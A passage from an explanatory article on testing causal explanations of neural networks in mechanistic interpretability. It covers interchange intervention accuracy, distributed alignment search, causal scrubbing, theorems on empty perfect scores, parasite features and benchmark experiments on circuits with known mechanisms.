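None of this contradicts Geiger, Harding and Icard. They claim that the simple model holds for inputs of 0 and 1, and their definition counts only internal values that those inputs can produce. Whether a perfect match on a restricted range is good enough remains in dispute. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar case, in which a simple model fits perfectly while two inputs always agree but gives a wrong answer once they can differ. The post rejects the defence that the simple model was never meant for those inputs, on the grounds that the point of interpretability is to learn how an algorithm works and perhaps use that to predict its behaviour.

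Geiger, Harding and Icard are close to this view when they discuss explanation as opposed to mere implementation. Their example is a child who solves the task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares two judgements of sameness, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, then the child should also solve the task with arrows. If the child fails, we should conclude that the child was tracking sameness only within some limited domain. They worry that a variable researchers locate in a neural network using a narrow set of inputs might likewise exist only on those inputs.

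### Learning the alignment map

In the XNOR network, each variable has its own neurons. Trained networks are rarely so tidy, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a small example why this matters. Their network computes "p and q" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two neurons holds a mixture of both:

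h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1.

Suppose we guess that h₁ stands for p. Let the base be p = 0, q = 1 and the source be p = 1, q = 1. Swapping p in the simple model makes both inputs true, so it predicts "true". In the network, the swap takes h₁ = 0.60 from the source and keeps h₂ = 0.94 from the base. These add up to 1.54, and the network answers "false". If we first rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, the two new coordinates are p and q themselves, and every swap gives the predicted answer. The explanation was therefore correct, and the wrong prediction came from mapping p to h₁.

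Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations automatically. It starts with a random rotation R of a hidden layer and assigns some of the rotated coordinates to a variable. For each training pair, it rotates the hidden values of the base and the source, copies the assigned coordinates from source to base, rotates back and lets the network finish its run. It then adjusts R by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the simple model's prediction. The network and the simple model stay fixed throughout. Researchers originally had to search by hand for the right number of coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number along with the rotation.

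Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on the task with two pairs of objects and looked for the two equality variables. With eight coordinates out of 16, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer. The best assignment of whole neurons they found by brute force reached 60%, compared with about 50% for chance. They also tried a rival simple model whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. It solves the task as well as the correct model, but its IIA stayed near 50%. So IIA can distinguish explanations that agree on every ordinary input.

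A second experiment gives more reason for caution. The researchers took a version of the language model BERT that judges whether one sentence implies another, for instance whether talking to someone in a taxi implies talking to someone in a car. Their simple model has one variable for whether the first word ("taxi") entails the second ("car"), and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the answer. This model reached an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation, learned within the coordinates for entailment, split them almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The network apparently stored the two words and not the relation between them. The same attempt on the equality network did no better than chance, which suggests that this network represents "same" as such.

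Both accounts of BERT do well when a tester swaps all of those coordinates together. But the account with two words also covers changes that the other doesn't, such as changing only the part for "car". This makes it the deeper account by Hitchcock and Woodward's standard, and finding it took an additional kind of swap.

### How new the test pairs are

DAS trains the map to maximize the same quantity that IIA measures, so the choice of pairs used to compute the reported score matters a great deal. In these first experiments, Geiger, Wu and colleagues reported IIA on the training pairs, with none held out. Their results showed that DAS had found a map that fits those pairs, but not that it would work on others. A fitted map with enough freedom can score well even on an untrained network.

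Later researchers usually train the map on one set of interventions and measure IIA on new ones, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as standard practice. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) use three sets. They use the first to find which parts of the network respond to swaps in the way a variable should, and the second to choose settings, including how many parts to combine and how strongly to change them. They use the third only for the final score, so picking the best of many candidates cannot inflate it.

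Testing on new inputs meets the first of the four senses of "held out" described earlier. It also partly meets the second, since new sources bring new internal values into the network. But the swap always takes place at the variable's mapped location, so IIA doesn't test the explanation on other parts of the network. Every test is also an interchange intervention, so IIA doesn't show whether the explanation holds for new kinds of intervention.

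The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues goes a little further by including a private test set for each task, alongside training, validation and public test sets. Participants cannot see the private set, and they submit their map to a server, which runs the swaps. In the indirect-object task, the private sentences follow the same kind of template as the public ones but contain names and objects that don't occur in the public data. They therefore also provide a modest test on a new input distribution.

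### Results from a shared benchmark

The causal-variable part of the benchmark covers four tasks, including two-digit addition and easy school science questions with four options. Mueller and colleagues only use questions that the network answers correctly both with and without the changes they make to create a source, so a low score reflects a poor explanation or a poor map rather than a network that can't do the task.

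For the science questions, their simple model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. To separate these two variables, they change both the order of the options and the letters. Suppose the base question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is right, while the source question uses K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is right. The network should answer A, the fourth letter in the base, if the swapped values encode the position, and D if they encode the letter.

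The table shows IIA in percent at the best layer for two language models, Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). It compares DAS with three alternatives. The first learns which neurons to swap. The second learns which sparse autoencoder features to swap. A sparse autoencoder rewrites hidden values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The third and crudest alternative swaps the entire hidden vector.

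| Variable and model | DAS | Selected neurons | Autoencoder features | Entire vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, Gemma-2 | 94 | 99 | 89 | 100 |
| Answer letter, Llama-3.1 | 99 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Position, Gemma-2 | 88 | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Position, Llama-3.1 | 84 | 82 | 67 | 72 |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 37 | 45 | 46 | 36 |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 66 | 64 | 60 | 46 |

The perfect scores in this table are the least informative. Replacing everything at a point where the network has already computed its answer letter also copies the source's letter, so we learn little about how the network computed it. The position results are more informative because DAS beats swapping the entire vector by 12 to 14 points, so it has isolated something that specifically carries the position. Overall, Mueller and colleagues found that DAS was the best method and that the autoencoder features were no better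 than plain neurons.

Accuracy is low for the carry. Even the best map for Gemma-2 fails on more than half of the swaps, and the best for Llama-3.1 fails on about a third. These models may not add by carrying the one. Or they may do so, but with the carry stored in a place the methods didn't cover or in a form they couldn't detect, as in the network with the 20-degree rotation.

Later work on the benchmark has mostly reduced the computation needed for the search. Using Gemma-2 on the benchmark's simpler multiple-choice questions, Chang and colleagues came within 3.5 percentage points of DAS's accuracy without learning a rotation. When they used their method only to choose where to apply DAS, accuracy was close to that of a full search and the computation ran about 20 times faster.

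### What an average of 78% can hide

A middling score like those for the carry is hard to interpret because the explanation might be slightly wrong on every input, or completely right on some inputs and useless on the rest. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to distinguish these cases.

They call two inputs interchange-consistent if swaps in both directions between them give the predicted answers. Then they draw a graph in which every input is a point and a line joins each consistent pair. If every pair in a group is joined, the explanation holds completely on those inputs. Since a few failures would break up an otherwise good group, in practice they look for groups with at least 98% of the possible lines.

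Their clearest example is a version of GPT-2 small they trained to evaluate the formula (o₁ and o₂) or o₃. Each of o₁, o₂ and o₃ is true half the time, and the model is right on 99.7% of test inputs. They started with a deliberately crude explanation whose only variable is the final answer. At one point in the middle of the network, DAS found a map for this variable with an IIA of about 78%.

The graph split the inputs into two groups according to whether "o₁ and o₂" was true or false. Swaps within each group nearly always worked, while swaps between the groups often failed. This is because the answer is just o₃ when "o₁ and o₂" is false, so a place in the network that carries only o₃ will look as though it carries the whole answer.

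We can check this diagnosis with arithmetic. Suppose the place carries only o₃. The prediction can fail only if o₃ is false in the source, which happens half the time, and "o₁ and o₂" is true in exactly one of the two inputs, which happens in 3 cases out of 8. So the prediction fails 3 times in 16, and IIA should be about 81%, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues measured.

They then added "o₁ and o₂" to the simple model as a separate variable, and DAS found a nearly perfect map for it elsewhere in the network. They repeated the procedure on a less perfect match in an earlier layer and found o₁ as well, thereby recovering the full structure of the formula. The added variables make explicit what the crude explanation had left implicit, as Newton's theory did with the planet's mass.

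Sorting inputs by whether the explanation worked on them is risky, because anyone can get a perfect score by discarding the failures. Li and colleagues guard against this by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. The classifier succeeded in the example, so the boundary is real. But a group can still be consistent for an uninteresting reason. Whenever "o₁ and o₂" is true, the whole formula is true, so the explanation predicts that swaps within that group will never change the answer. Agreement there shows only that it correctly predicted no change.

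### What the score leaves out

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, raise a more basic objection. Researchers who use IIA write down a complete algorithm, with variables and rules that connect them, but the formula for IIA uses only the algorithm's answer after a swap. Any other algorithm that gives the same answers would get the same score, however differently it works inside.

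They illustrate this without specifying the algorithm the network uses to find the right option. For a multiple-choice question, they give only the four possible letters and the rule that a swap should make the network choose the letter at the source's position. With only this information, their method learned maps about as good as those of DAS on the benchmark when both had the same data and training budget.

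This is a fair criticism of how people describe their results. A high IIA for position supports the claim that certain internal values carry the position and that the answer depends on them, but it doesn't show how the network computed the position. The simple model that Mueller and colleagues use for these questions doesn't explain this either, since it gets the position from a lookup table.

But IIA does test some internal structure. In the XNOR network, a tester can swap B₁ alone, B₂ alone, or both from different sources, and an explanation without intermediate variables couldn't predict the results. Each variable that researchers add to a simple model and test adds predictions that the explanation can get wrong. The criticism applies to whatever lies between the variables they swap.

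In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) define a stricter standard, "mechanism-level" causal abstraction, in which every rule of the simple model must correspond to some part of the network that does the same job. Matching answers to interventions would not be enough to meet it. They leave open how often typical examples would meet this standard.

IIA also leaves out the parts of the network that an explanation treats as irrelevant. Causal scrubbing, an older test that Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, concentrates on these parts. All its predictions are that nothing will change. If, according to an explanation, only one fact about the input matters at a certain place in the network, we should be able to replace the values there with those from any other input that shares this fact. If the explanation treats a part as irrelevant, we should be able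 to replace its values with those from a random input. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the explanation permits at once and measures how much of the network's average performance remains.

In the XNOR network, the simple model implies that any pair of unequal inputs can replace any other without changing the output. This is true when the inputs are 0 or 1, since replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) leaves the difference at 1. It fails with real numbers. If both pairs differ by 1, the network outputs yes, but replacing the second pair with one that differs by 0.004 changes the output to no.

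Predicting no change is risky here because the replacements can destroy the network's performance if the explanation omits something important. The risk grows with how much the explanation allows us to replace. If every detail of the input matters everywhere under the explanation, we can replace nothing, and the explanation passes automatically. An explanation can likewise pass if it includes ten variables when only two have any effect, because scrubbing never gives the other eight a different value to see whether the answer changes. Interchange interventions do, and they would show that the eight have no effect as soon as the explanation predicted a change that didn't happen.

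## Arguments and theorems on how cheap a perfect score can be

The easiest way to get a perfect score on unseen interventions is to submit a copy of the network as its own explanation. The tester gets the copy's predictions by running it under the same interventions, so they always match the network's behavior. This works even for kinds of intervention nobody had thought of before the test, so holding out interventions doesn't prevent it.

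### Why more detail always wins

Hitchcock and Woodward's standard justifies the copy's score. If adding variables for attention heads makes an explanation deeper, then a description of every neuron is deeper than a circuit explanation. The complete list of weights is deeper still, because it is the only one of the three that lets us predict what would happen if one weight were 0.3 instead of 0.2.

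Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, raised this problem for Woodward's account of explanation in general. If the best explanation is the one that answers the most what-if questions, the more detailed explanation is always better. For example, we could explain a car's acceleration by the pressure on the pedal alone, or by the pedal together with all the parts of the engine. The explanation that includes the engine answers every question that the shorter one does, and also covers what would happen if the usual link between pedal and acceleration broke. But many philosophers think that less detailed explanations are sometimes the best, such as when psychologists and economists explain events by anger or interest rates without mentioning particles.

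A tester could instead ask only about the variables that the explanation names, as IIA does. The copy then loses its advantage on questions about single weights. But the copy and the alignment map together still answer all the remaining questions correctly, so they tie with a perfect explanation and beat an imperfect one. The restriction also leaves open which variables the tester should ask about. Woodward's account sets almost no limits on this choice, because it counts anything that can take at least two values as a variable.

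Woodward's own answer was proportionality, which should favour "red" over "scarlet" as an explanation of the pigeon's pecking. His definition requires each value of the cause to go with a different value of the effect. Franklin-Hall points out that a very specific variable can also meet this requirement if we choose its values carefully. Suppose the variable's only values are "scarlet" and "cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the match is perfect, and proportionality gives no reason to prefer "red".

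Requiring a variable's values to cover every way of producing the effect or its absence would exclude variables like "scarlet or cyan", since "red or not red" covers more cases, but it would also lead to explanations no scientist would give. The pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain, so the requirement would make "red target, food, tickling or brain stimulation" a better variable than "red target". Franklin-Hall concludes that Woodward's account needs stricter limits on what counts as a good variable.

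The same choice arises in networks. A variable could have just two values, the exact hidden activations for 17 + 25 and those for 30 + 47, which would make it as narrow as "scarlet or cyan". At the other extreme, a variable could stand for "whatever makes the model answer 42". An explanation using that variable would hold very widely but give almost no information about how the model adds.

### Charging for complexity

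The most direct way to keep the perfect copy from winning is to subtract points for length. Suppose the copy scores 100% and takes 10,000 statements to write down, a circuit explanation scores 90% with 20 statements, and always predicting "nothing changes" scores 60% with one. The circuit explanation then ranks first for any penalty between about 0.001 and 1.6 percentage points per statement, so the tester can rule out both extremes without setting the penalty precisely.

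The penalty per statement matters much more when comparing explanations with similar scores. Suppose another circuit explanation gets 93% with 60 statements. The shorter one ranks higher only if the penalty is more than 0.075 points per statement, and nothing about the network determines whether it should be. Length also depends on vocabulary. If someone coined a single word for "shown red, fed, tickled or stimulated", Franklin-Hall's absurd explanation would be as short as the one about red.

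A preference for simplicity can favour a slightly wrong explanation over one with a perfect score. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the XNOR model except that it treats one pair of different inputs as the same, and so gives the wrong answer. A model that included this exception would score 100%, slightly more than the plain XNOR model. They suggest that the plain model could still be the better explanation, because it lets us say that the network mistook two different things for the same thing, and because simpler algorithms may be more useful for prediction.

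### Any algorithm on any network

A copy of the network is easy to recognize, but a short, readable algorithm can also get a perfect score without explaining how the network works, if the alignment map is complicated enough. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under five assumptions, that for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, there is an alignment map that gives the algorithm an IIA of exactly 100%. The map has to be reversible, as a rotation is, but it can otherwise be arbitrarily complicated.

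| Assumption | What it means | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could list all possible inputs one by one | True of text and digital images |
| Injective layers | Two different inputs never produce the same hidden values | Almost certain for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding |
| Reachable outputs | At every layer, some hidden values lead to each possible answer | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice |
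| Enough room | The algorithm's variables fit into the layers in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | True of most reasonable algorithms and large networks |
| Correct answers | The network solves the task | True of successfully trained networks |

The proof constructs a map that works like a codebook. Since no two inputs share the same hidden values, the map can translate those values into a code in which every coordinate identifies the whole input. In the addition example, with 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, every coordinate of the source's code contains the complete sum, "30 + 47", including the coordinate that is supposed to stand for the carry.

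The tester now copies the carry coordinate from the source to the base. This produces a mixed code that no ordinary input has, with one coordinate identifying 30 + 47 and the others identifying 17 + 25. Someone who knows both sums can work out that the algorithm would answer 32. The map has to translate the mixed code back into hidden values, and since the code has no other use, the map's builder can pick any hidden values that make the network answer 32, such as values very close to those for 16 + 16. There are uncountably many suitable values and only countably many mixed codes, so the builder can give each code different values.

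The network contributes little to this success beyond its ability to output "32". The codebook supplies the step from the carry to the answer, and could do the same for any other correct method of addition. The codebook fits because someone wrote the answers into it, as with the Goodmanized law of fall.

### Passing the test with untrained networks

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map in practice. To test this, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network and trained it in the same way. They first studied a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the task of comparing two pairs of objects. With rotations, IIA for the two equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network represents these variables earlier. With the more flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it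 no longer gave evidence about where the network represents them.

They then tried a network with random weights, which can't do the task. With the most complex map, the best of five runs still reached an IIA above 80%, compared with about 50% for chance.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots from different stages of training, on a version of the sentence task. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the pattern is ABBA, so the algorithm answers "Juana". For untrained models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, the flexible map reached an IIA of 100%. The two smallest models never learn the task, and their IIA was lower after training than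 before.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A perfect IIA is possible even when the network does not solve the task, because a swap lets the map steer the output. The score therefore measured what the network and the map could do together, and the map had been trained on a million interventions.

### Would new inputs expose the problem?

Sutter and colleagues measured these scores on test sentences held out from the training data, but this usual precaution did not expose the problem. The test sentences still used the same names as the training sentences. When the researchers trained and tested on different sets of names, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the flexible map still reached 100%, and a rotation also did reasonably well.

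New inputs also make a difference in another case from the same research. In the task with two pairs of objects, the rival model that stores the first object's identity did no better than chance, even with the flexible map. The map scored no higher than 55% on its own training examples when there were 1.28 million of them, but above 99% when there were only 1,000. Apparently it could memorize the answers to 1,000 examples but couldn't learn a rule that covered the larger set.

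Testing on sufficiently different inputs can therefore expose some empty matches. An untrained copy of the network is also a useful control, because if an explanation scores as well on the copy as on the trained network, its score is no evidence about what the network learned. But new inputs cannot expose every empty match, even in principle, because the map in the theorem holds for every possible input in the task.

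### Would new kinds of intervention expose it?

Like IIA, the theorem covers only internal values that real inputs can produce. The codebook gives no reason to expect success on other values. For example, if a tester applied Hitchcock and Woodward's neighbourhood requirement and moved the carry coordinate only a tenth of the way towards its new value, the resulting code would usually have no entry in the codebook, and the network's answer could be anything.

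A tester could also zero an ordinary neuron. Often, no setting of the algorithm's variables corresponds to this change, so the explanation makes no prediction. If missing predictions count as failures, its score falls.

However, a new kind of intervention is a good test only if nobody has used it to build the map, so the tester has to keep it secret until the map is final. If the builder knew in advance that the test would include steps of one tenth, they could presumably add those cases to the codebook, since there are always more hidden values to assign to them.

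Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, provide a practical example of a test that goes beyond interchange. They first show that a simple linear map can pass for the wrong reason. Imagine a model in which one internal value, n, determines the verb. Negative values give "is" and positive values give "are". Another value, g, records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but no later part of the model uses it. With made-up numbers, the internal values are as follows:

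| Subject | g | n | g + n | g − n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | is |
| The woman | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | is |

Suppose someone claims that the model uses plural verbs for women, and maps the variable "gender" to g + n. Apart from a change of scale, this is a rotation by 45 degrees. To test the claim, we copy g + n = 1 from the woman's sentence into the man's and leave g − n at −1. This gives g = 0 and n = 1, so the model outputs "are", as the absurd explanation predicted. The swap used a difference in gender to change the value for number, although the model never connects the two.

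Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction in the hidden values separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They also prove a version for rotations under stricter conditions. Testing on new inputs won't necessarily help, because the map keeps working on any input that the first direction separates equally well.

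Most parasite features are harmless because nobody would believe the explanation they support, such as that women take plural verbs. A plausible explanation is more likely to mislead, and the carry in two-digit addition is a plausible one. DAS with plain rotations had done poorly on the carry in Llama-3.1. Sutter and colleagues added a small linear adjustment to two of the rotated coordinates, and the resulting map controlled the tens digit more accurately on held-out sums. This improvement could easily be mistaken for evidence that they had found the carry.

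To check, they removed those two coordinates from the model's hidden values. If the model relied on them for carrying, it should have got many sums wrong. But its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left accuracy at 99.1% on average. A similar map could also use the difference between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying.

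The ablation is good but not conclusive evidence against this map. Sutter and colleagues note that models can compensate for missing parts, as GPT-2 small did when backup heads took over from the name movers. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret such cases. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion that used directions with no effect on the output, and Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation might partly lie along such directions. Sutter and colleagues answer that a test which accepts any pair of suitable directions, however unrelated, can't reliably show what the model does.

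### Limiting the alignment map

A common way to avoid these problems is to allow only simple maps. The 2025 theorem doesn't apply to rotations, because they can't encode a whole sum in every coordinate and then decode each mixture separately. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and defines a representation using linear maps that can't stretch differences between hidden values. This limit would rule out parasite features that depend on amplifying a weak signal, but not all parasite features, since it still allows rotations.

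Simple maps can also miss real variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols. When the same symbol occurs at several positions, the network stores all the occurrences along one line and distinguishes the positions by order of magnitude, so no rotation can separate them. They knew of no similar case in a large pretrained language model, which makes rotations a reasonable default there. But a low score with a rotation might only mean that the limit to rotations was too strict.

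Researchers could report how complex a map has to be before an explanation scores well, instead of fixing a limit in advance. The Pythia experiments suggest that this would be informative, because simpler maps were enough once the model had learned the task. The largest model started to learn the sentence task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers reached this level only later, and IIA with a rotation rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

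Even so, someone has to decide how much complexity is too much. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an older debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a property from a network's hidden values. A complex probe may learn the property itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorize, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring how short a description of the data it allows. None of these proposals settled the debate. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because of their own results, but say they can't justify this formally.

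It seems best for the score to penalize the combined complexity of the algorithm and the map. Otherwise, anyone can make an explanation look simple by moving its complicated part into the map. A combined penalty still leaves open how to set its size, but it makes it harder to pair a readable algorithm with a codebook hidden in the map.

### Many perfect explanations of six neurons

The perfect scores in the last few examples depended too much on the maps. Méloux and colleagues showed that many explanations can get perfect scores even with a much simpler method. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

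They looked for circuits that compute XOR without the rest of the network, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found 25 interpretations that fit the neurons' values exactly.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that could stand for its variables. They tried only two algorithms:

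- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, and there were 159 perfect ways of mapping them onto the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where in the network each variable is.

The two algorithms always give the same output, but they differ internally. Suppose A and B are both false in the base and both true in the source. In the first algorithm, copying the value of "A or B" from source to base changes the answer to true. In the second, both internal variables are false for both inputs, so copying either one changes nothing. Both algorithms can have a perfect IIA because each is scored on swaps at its own locations in the network, and those locations may differ.

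This problem is less serious for a measure of depth than it seems. If two explanations disagree about some possible intervention, an experimenter can run it on the network, and at least one of them will lose points. Explanations that agree about every possible intervention are equally deep on Hitchcock and Woodward's account, so we can choose the simpler one. The danger is in scoring each explanation only on interventions on the parts of the network it covers, because incompatible explanations can then get the same perfect score.

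Méloux and colleagues consider whether we need a unique explanation. Many philosophers accept that several explanations of one thing can be correct, for instance when they serve different purposes or describe it at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues tried to rule this out by keeping the purpose and the method of simplification fixed. They suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that helps them predict or control the network, but that those who want a single explanation will need stricter criteria, or several different tests that it must pass together.

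The numbers come from XOR, which is an unusually easy case. Apart from small amounts of noise, it has only four different inputs, so an explanation has few ways to fail. Larger networks have many more inputs and possible swaps, which should rule out more candidate explanations, but they also have far more places to look for a match.

### Which mappings explain

Geiger, Harding and Icard reply to the 2025 theorem and connect it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who warned that under a loose definition, almost any physical system would implement almost any computation. They accept the theorem but keep their broad definition of implementation. The strange maps give a kind of control over the network, since for every change to the algorithm's variables, some matching operation produces the predicted result.

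However, they doubt that every such match is a good explanation. Their example is another circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. It computes whether the first pair matches, and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Although it never compares the second pair separately, we can still recover B₂, the XNOR model's variable for the second pair, because that pair matches exactly when the circuit's two values are equal.

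It is hard to change B₁, the variable for the first pair, without affecting B₂. To set B₁ to 1, we have to fix the circuit's first value at 1 and replace the rule for its final answer with one that uses only the second pair. That means rewriting part of the circuit, and we learn less about how the original circuit works by asking what a rewritten one would do.

Geiger, Harding and Icard judge whether a mapping is explanatory by whether it helps us predict what the network will do in new situations. Researchers observe only a small sample of a network's behaviour. They may also want to know how further training would change it, and the tasks they care about rarely have exact boundaries. A mapping that follows how the network actually works should still hold in these cases, while an artificial one probably won't. As evidence, they cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which variables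 located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task where other prediction methods failed.

The experiment with new names supports this view because it distinguished a trained model from an untrained one, which ordinary test sentences had failed to do. Parasite features are a harder case because a map that combines two unrelated directions can work on held-out sums without explaining how the model adds. Testing more sums of the same kind won't reveal this, so we have to predict something the map wasn't trained to control, such as what happens when we remove the supposed carry or ask the model to add longer numbers.

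## Experiments on networks whose mechanism is known

To check whether a score favours the right explanation, researchers need a network whose explanation they already know. Circuits found in language models aren't suitable, because they may be wrong. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) swapped values in GPT-2 small on 10,000 examples of the sentence task, and some components outside Wang and colleagues' circuit changed the answer more often than some inside it. If a score disagreed with that circuit, nobody could tell which was wrong. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to get provably correct circuits for real-world transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Researchers therefore start from an explanation and build a network to fit it.

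### Building the network from the explanation

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose basic operations match what transformer components can do. For example, a program might compute, at each letter of a string, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The first step marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0. The second averages the marks so far, which an attention head can do by attending equally to every position up to the current one. The compiler assigns each step to a component and sets the weights without training, so anyone who has the program knows what each component computes.

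Compiled networks look little like trained ones, however. Most of their weights are zero, and they use only a small part of their internal values, so a method that works on them might fail on an ordinary network. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to follow the compiled programs. They gave each network spare attention heads, picked at random which heads would carry out the program's steps, and combined three penalties during training:

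- They swapped a circuit component's value between two inputs, made the matching swap in the compiled network, and penalized any difference between the two outputs.
- They swapped the value of a component outside the circuit and penalized the network if its output was no longer correct for the base input.
- They ran the network without any swap and penalized wrong answers.

They added the penalty on components outside the circuit to an older training method. Networks trained without the penalty still reached an IIA of 100%, but the excluded components continued to affect the output. This confirms experimentally that a circuit can have a perfect IIA and still be incomplete.

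InterpBench has 86 of these networks. The circuits for 85 of them come from compiled programs, and the other network uses a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit.

### Where the known mechanism stops holding

Gupta and colleagues used only interchange interventions in training, so any other kind of intervention is a held-out test of the known mechanism itself. They tried two other kinds on their 16 main networks. The circuits remained accurate under mean ablation, where most of the excluded components changed no outputs and the worst changed 9%, but not under zero ablation. In one network, half of the excluded components changed at least 75% of the outputs when set to zero. In another, zeroing the circuit's own components changed nothing, while zeroing one of the excluded components changed 10% of the outputs.

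Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. These points could both be right, because the training penalty stops an excluded component from passing on anything that varies with the input but lets it supply a constant, which only zeroing removes, as with the neurons that Yavuz studied. The program correctly describes how the output depends on the input but leaves out the constants that the network needs to implement the program. Even here, where researchers chose the mechanism in advance, the explanation has a limited range of invariance.

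### Rival circuits of the same size

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten InterpBench networks to test whether faithfulness, the score that usually guides the search for circuits, can be higher for the worse of two circuits. The paper also included four tasks in pretrained language models for which earlier researchers had published circuits: the sentence task, completing the documentation of a Python function, forming an acronym, and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", and any later year is correct.

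For each task, they took the known or published circuit as a reference and made alternatives by randomly replacing some of its connections with an equal number from outside it. They replaced anything from a single connection to three-quarters of them. In the acronym task, they swapped whole heads instead. All the circuits in a comparison were therefore the same size, so none could do worse merely because it had fewer parts.

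They then measured every circuit in two ways. On 100 validation prompts, they computed its faithfulness by replacing the signals on all connections outside the circuit and comparing the resulting probabilities with the intact model's. The replacements were values from another prompt (which they call resampling), averages or zeros. Their main measure of the difference was the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. On 100 separate test prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, always using resampling. For Greater-Than, they counted correct answers instead. They call a pair of circuits misranked when the one with the better faithfulness does worse on the test prompts.

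In Greater-Than, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits when measured with resampling ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation, which is about as bad as chance. In the pairs that zero ablation misranked, the circuit with the better score did 25.5 percentage points worse on average. Replacing half of the published circuit's connections cut its accuracy on the test prompts from 99.7% to an average of 56%, yet 26 of the 30 circuits damaged this way got a better faithfulness score than the original under zero ablation.

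In the most extreme case, an InterpBench network, replacing three-quarters of the true circuit's connections reduced agreement with the intact network from 99.9% to an average of 11%. Yet all 30 of these scrambled circuits scored better than the true one under zero ablation. Geng and colleagues generated them at random before scoring any, so they were not selected to exploit the score.

### Circuits from automated searches

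In practice, researchers choose between circuits produced by a search, so Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with four common search methods. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes connections whose replacement makes little difference. EAP estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. EAP-IG refines this by combining gradients from several points. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep through training. They ran each method 30 times per task and collected 1,680 circuits, again matched in size to the reference. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked two circuits from the same method and task.

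| Circuits | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models, EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Pretrained models, EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Pretrained models, ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Pretrained models, Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| Pretrained models, all methods | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| InterpBench, all methods | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |

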